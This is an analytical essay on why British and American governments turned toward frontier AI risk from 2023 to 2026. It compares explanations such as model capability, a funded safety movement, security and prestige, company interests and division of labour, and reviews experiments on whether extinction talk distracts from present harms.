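People have explained the shift in five main ways: officials responded as models became more capable; a well-funded movement supplied people and ideas; governments wanted security and prestige; AI companies preferred a focus on distant risks to regulation in the present; or officials simply divided the work, giving bias to regulators and frontier models to new units. Several could be true at once, but their predictions differ.

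### Spring 2023, by date

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which the company said got top-level scores on tests including the bar exam. GPT-4 still had some of the older model's main limitations, according to *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023).

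Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization", but also of propaganda and lost jobs, and it asked for watermarks, audits and liability for harm. Over 31,000 people have signed it.

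In mid-April Ian Hogarth, then a technology investor with no government post, warned in a Financial Times essay that "God-like AI could be a force beyond our control or understanding" (quoted in Longreads, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they still presented as an adoption project.

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) gives their joint statement, which says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 30 May all three executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders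 did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In June Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce.

Ministers announced an adoption project nearly six weeks after GPT-4's release, so the release alone hadn't persuaded them to test models for danger. A month later, the joint statement with the three executives gave the taskforce a second job, to "advance approaches to AI safety", although OpenAI had made no comparable advance in the meantime. The change may have been less sudden inside government. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring, and TIME later described its purpose as leading AI safety research.

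The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Timing | Staff | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Action follows new abilities or incidents | People who can test models | Testing continues while abilities grow |
| A funded movement | Action follows the movement's campaigns | People with ties to the movement | Testing shrinks if the movement's allies lose office |
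| Security and prestige | Action follows foreign rivalry or a chance to lead | Intelligence and defence officials | Security work continues, and prestige projects fade |
| Companies' interests | Action comes when rules on present uses are close | People from AI companies | Testing stays voluntary under any party |
| Division of labour | New units open while older bodies keep or gain work | Different specialists in each body | Both kinds of work continue |

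### More capable models

Officials themselves mostly attributed the shift to advances in AI. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Clifford told MPs that the summit's timing and focus on safety made sense only in the context of the technology. He said that consumers and businesses already had very powerful systems and that investment had been extraordinary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in its founding paper for the AI Safety Institute that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe".

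Another explanation is that private companies were building these systems, so governments couldn't see the work from the inside as they had with earlier technologies. Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until 2023, none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. This explains why ministers wanted their own unit to examine models, and why they hired people with the skills to do it.

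The abilities of AI models at the time don't explain so well why ministers feared catastrophic risks in particular. By AISI's later measurements, the models of 2023 were still poor at hacking and at copying themselves. The faults that ordinary users saw in GPT-4 were mostly mistakes. Ministers were acting on a forecast of what later models would do, which has held up well for hacking. The shift therefore also depended on people making that forecast and bringing it to a prime minister.

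Improvements in AI models also do not explain the events of early 2025. Models were improving quickly, yet Britain and the US both moved away from the word "safety", and the Paris summit was largely about investment. Ministers seem to react much more to conspicuous events, such as ChatGPT's success, than to steady improvement.

### A funded movement

For years before ChatGPT, a community of researchers and donors, many of them from effective altruism, had been working on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) draws on the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions to describe how it grows and spreads its ideas. A computer science student might join a reading group, discuss AI on one of the forums, choose a career on the community's advice and end up building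 language models at a company. Meanwhile, the same community might start to influence the officials who deal with that company.

Money helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through a fund that closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community stayed strong after the fund closed, and that news coverage of existential risk led policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to it for solutions. But they deliberately studied only this community, so they can't say whether it had more influence than, for example, company lobbyists or the security services.

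Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by the Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI each had such a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would divert Congress from rules on more immediate harms.

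The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical skills and places them in government. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to this criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, which included auditing AI tools for equity.

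Later reporting partly supports both sides. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A source close to Horizon said the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies their funder has a stake in.

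Zwetsloot's reply addresses the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders, but a fellowship can also change a debate through the kinds of experts it places in government. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A senator whose staff includes a biotechnologist rather than a civil rights lawyer will probably hear more about pathogens and less about hiring software.

The sums were small by Washington's standards. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year. The most direct evidence of influence concerns the White House rather than Congress. The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".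 Matheny has been described as a "luminary" of effective altruism. President Biden signed the executive order on AI that month. Matheny was speaking to RAND's own staff and had reason to play up their success, but the order did cover the movement's main concerns.

In Britain, Byline Times (2023) asked who was on the Frontier AI Taskforce, what motivated the government's strategy and whether public money would benefit private interests. The government answered that Hogarth was responsible for dealing with any conflict between business interests and public duties, but Byline Times also wanted to know about the taskforce's other members.

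Staff lists can't show how much the movement mattered, because a government that only wanted competent testers would have hired much the same people as one under the movement's influence. In 2023 few people had studied how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and many of them were in the movement or at AI companies. The April 2023 sequence is better evidence because in that case the ideas came before the dangerous abilities.

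The law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that the AI safety movement has changed much. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier 2024) cites the pause letter as an effort that made headlines and "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". Frazier also accepts that officials in the US, Britain and the EU took up concerns that began in this community. Both points seem right, since the movement was much better at getting governments to study the risk than to restrain anyone.

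### Security and prestige

The taskforce's advisory board was the first visible sign of the security services' interest. The Edinburgh Futures Institute pointed out in a critical post that the government described the board as spanning "AI Research and National Security". That description does not obviously include people who study discrimination or employment.

In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, Sunak also argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". In the same passage he called the taskforce's £100 million "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The comparison suggests that worry about the danger was not his only motive. The week before the summit, Heale reported in The Spectator that some people in Downing Street thought Sunak could score political wins on technology.

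Prestige may also explain why eight more governments acquired institutes so quickly. A government could join the group by renaming or linking bodies it already had, which required few resources and gave it a seat at international meetings.

Security concerns explain the timing of the 2023 shift less well. American security experts had been studying AI since at least 2018, and the national commission on AI mostly feared that the US would adopt it too slowly. Rivalry with China by itself is a reason to build AI faster. Before security agencies wanted frontier testing, they had to believe that others could use a general-purpose model as a weapon, and that belief owed a lot to the researchers and campaigners who had been arguing for it.

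### Companies' interests

Critics have often said that talk of extinction serves the interests of technology companies and draws attention away from harms that AI has already done. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. A rule on biased hiring software would cost companies money now, while a warning about future models costs them nothing at first, makes their products sound powerful and helps their chief executives get meetings with prime ministers.

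There is evidence for this explanation. The three executives who met Sunak in May 2023 signed the extinction statement within a week. In a speech that autumn, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The companies gave his government access to their models voluntarily.

The 2025 philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* challenges the argument that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms. It examines whether each supposed effect of the talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from those harms. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the growth in hype and investment, and that this success then made people worry more about existential risk. Companies' statements show strong concern about immediate harms, since those can damage a brand. The paper also discusses agreements that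 suggest OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be hard to reconcile with using existential risk to hide present ones.

The timing doesn't fit Britain very well either. In March 2023, two months before Sunak's meeting, ministers said they would split responsibility for AI between existing regulators, Rappler reported, so companies had no strict new British law on present harms to deflect. The argument is more plausible for the United States, where Congress was considering what to regulate, and for the European Union, where the AI Act was close to agreement.

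But if the largest developers meant talk of catastrophe to protect them from regulation, it worked badly. The EU's rules for developers of the most powerful models took effect before its rules on recruitment and credit, which it postponed. In the US, the only compulsory duty in this area, Biden's reporting rule, applied to companies training frontier models. The industry was also divided. Meta did not join the extinction statement or, later, the EU's Code, and Mistral's supporters fought binding rules on models of any kind.

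The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that companies have had a lot of influence over the form of frontier policy. They got voluntary testing in Britain, and in his 2026 order Trump asked them for much less early access than a draft had proposed.

### A division of labour

British ministers could say in 2023 that existing regulators were already responsible for bias. Under the March 2023 plan, each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, so a data-protection or equality regulator could investigate a biased hiring tool. No regulator had the staff to find out whether a language model could help someone make a virus, and giving that job to a new unit was a sensible way to fill the gap. The plan came before the taskforce, so it was not invented afterwards to justify it.

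This explains only part of the shift, because not all of the older work kept its staff as the new work grew. The work on Britain's transparency records and NIST's face-recognition tests did, but DSIT broke up CDEI's successor, and ministers named nobody to test frontier models for bias after AISI stopped. Regulators had the legal duty, but testing a model also takes engineers and access to it.

The division of labour therefore explains reasonably well where officials thought work on bias belonged. It can't explain why they began to worry about catastrophe in 2023 rather than 2021, when the national AI strategy already mentioned the danger.

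### What happened when governments changed

Britain's change of government in 2024 does little to help choose between the explanations, because most of them fit what happened. Labour kept the institute, its chair and its voluntary access to models. Improving models, the security services' interest and companies' preference for voluntary testing could each explain this, since all three continued after the election. Prestige alone explains it poorly, because a new party had little reason to keep Sunak's showpiece.

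The American case is much harder to explain. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his officials dropped the word "safety". Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests possible reasons why politicians had become less interested in AI safety by 2025, including new governments, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. All of these still applied to the US in 2026, yet that year Trump signed an order on testing frontier models and announced a safety accord with their developers.

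The centre itself had never stopped testing models for dangerous abilities. What came back in 2026 was the president's interest.

The movement can't take much credit for governments' interest in frontier risk in 2026. Its allies had less access to the Trump White House than to Biden's, as Collin Burns's brief directorship of the centre seems to show, yet that interest didn't fade. The movement's earlier work may still have helped, since the unit that Biden's appointees built was already in place to sign agreements with developers when Trump's officials wanted them.

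Improvements in model capabilities best explain the timing. Trump's order came about two months after Anthropic's Mythos demonstrated how well a model could exploit software, and the accord followed real break-ins. The order's threshold covers only cyberattack, a capability models had already demonstrated, whereas Biden's order named several dangers that models had barely begun to demonstrate. Biden's officials therefore had to rely on people with theories about future risks, while Trump's could draw on reports of actual incidents.

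Security concerns explain which agency got the work. Trump put the National Security Agency in charge and kept the benchmarks secret, which no one would expect from an administration persuaded by AI safety researchers. Companies' interests explain why everything stayed voluntary, although Anthropic almost certainly did not want the export controls that the Commerce Department briefly placed on its models.

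The most likely explanation differs between the two years. In 2023, politicians paid attention to AI because of ChatGPT, and the movement and the companies told them what to fear. By 2026, the evidence came from the models themselves, and a government that disliked the movement's language responded through its security agencies.

### Whether catastrophic risk crowded out present harms

Many critics care less about where the new agenda came from than about what it replaced. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that for any risk, the worse the outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before sensible people can ignore it. That is a good reason to give catastrophe some attention, but it doesn't establish how many staff a minister should move from work on bias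 to provide it.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim of distraction on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants outside the control group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

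| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36, on ten-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear effect on capability, likelihood or impact |

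The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of five in February and 0.25 in June. But participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (P = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the impact rating rose slightly, but chance could easily explain the increase. That experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

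Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news. Even so, the simple version of the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias looks wrong.

A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of bias, but an official has limited time to work on both. A unit of 30 people that lent eight to a summit for six months would lose over a quarter of its working time for that period, and opinion polls would not show the loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites other researchers who think that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

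Public opinion probably had little to do with the new units' priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. If ministers had followed voters in 2023, they would have founded institutes to study work and discrimination.

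Neither the British nor the American government has published a full set of annual budgets and staff numbers that would show whether work on catastrophic risk took money from work on ethics and adoption. The minutes of CDEI's last board meeting are evidence that it took staff time, though on a small scale, over a few months in one country. This happened in the same year that the British government allocated £100 million to a new taskforce, so a shortage of money for AI can't have been the only reason.
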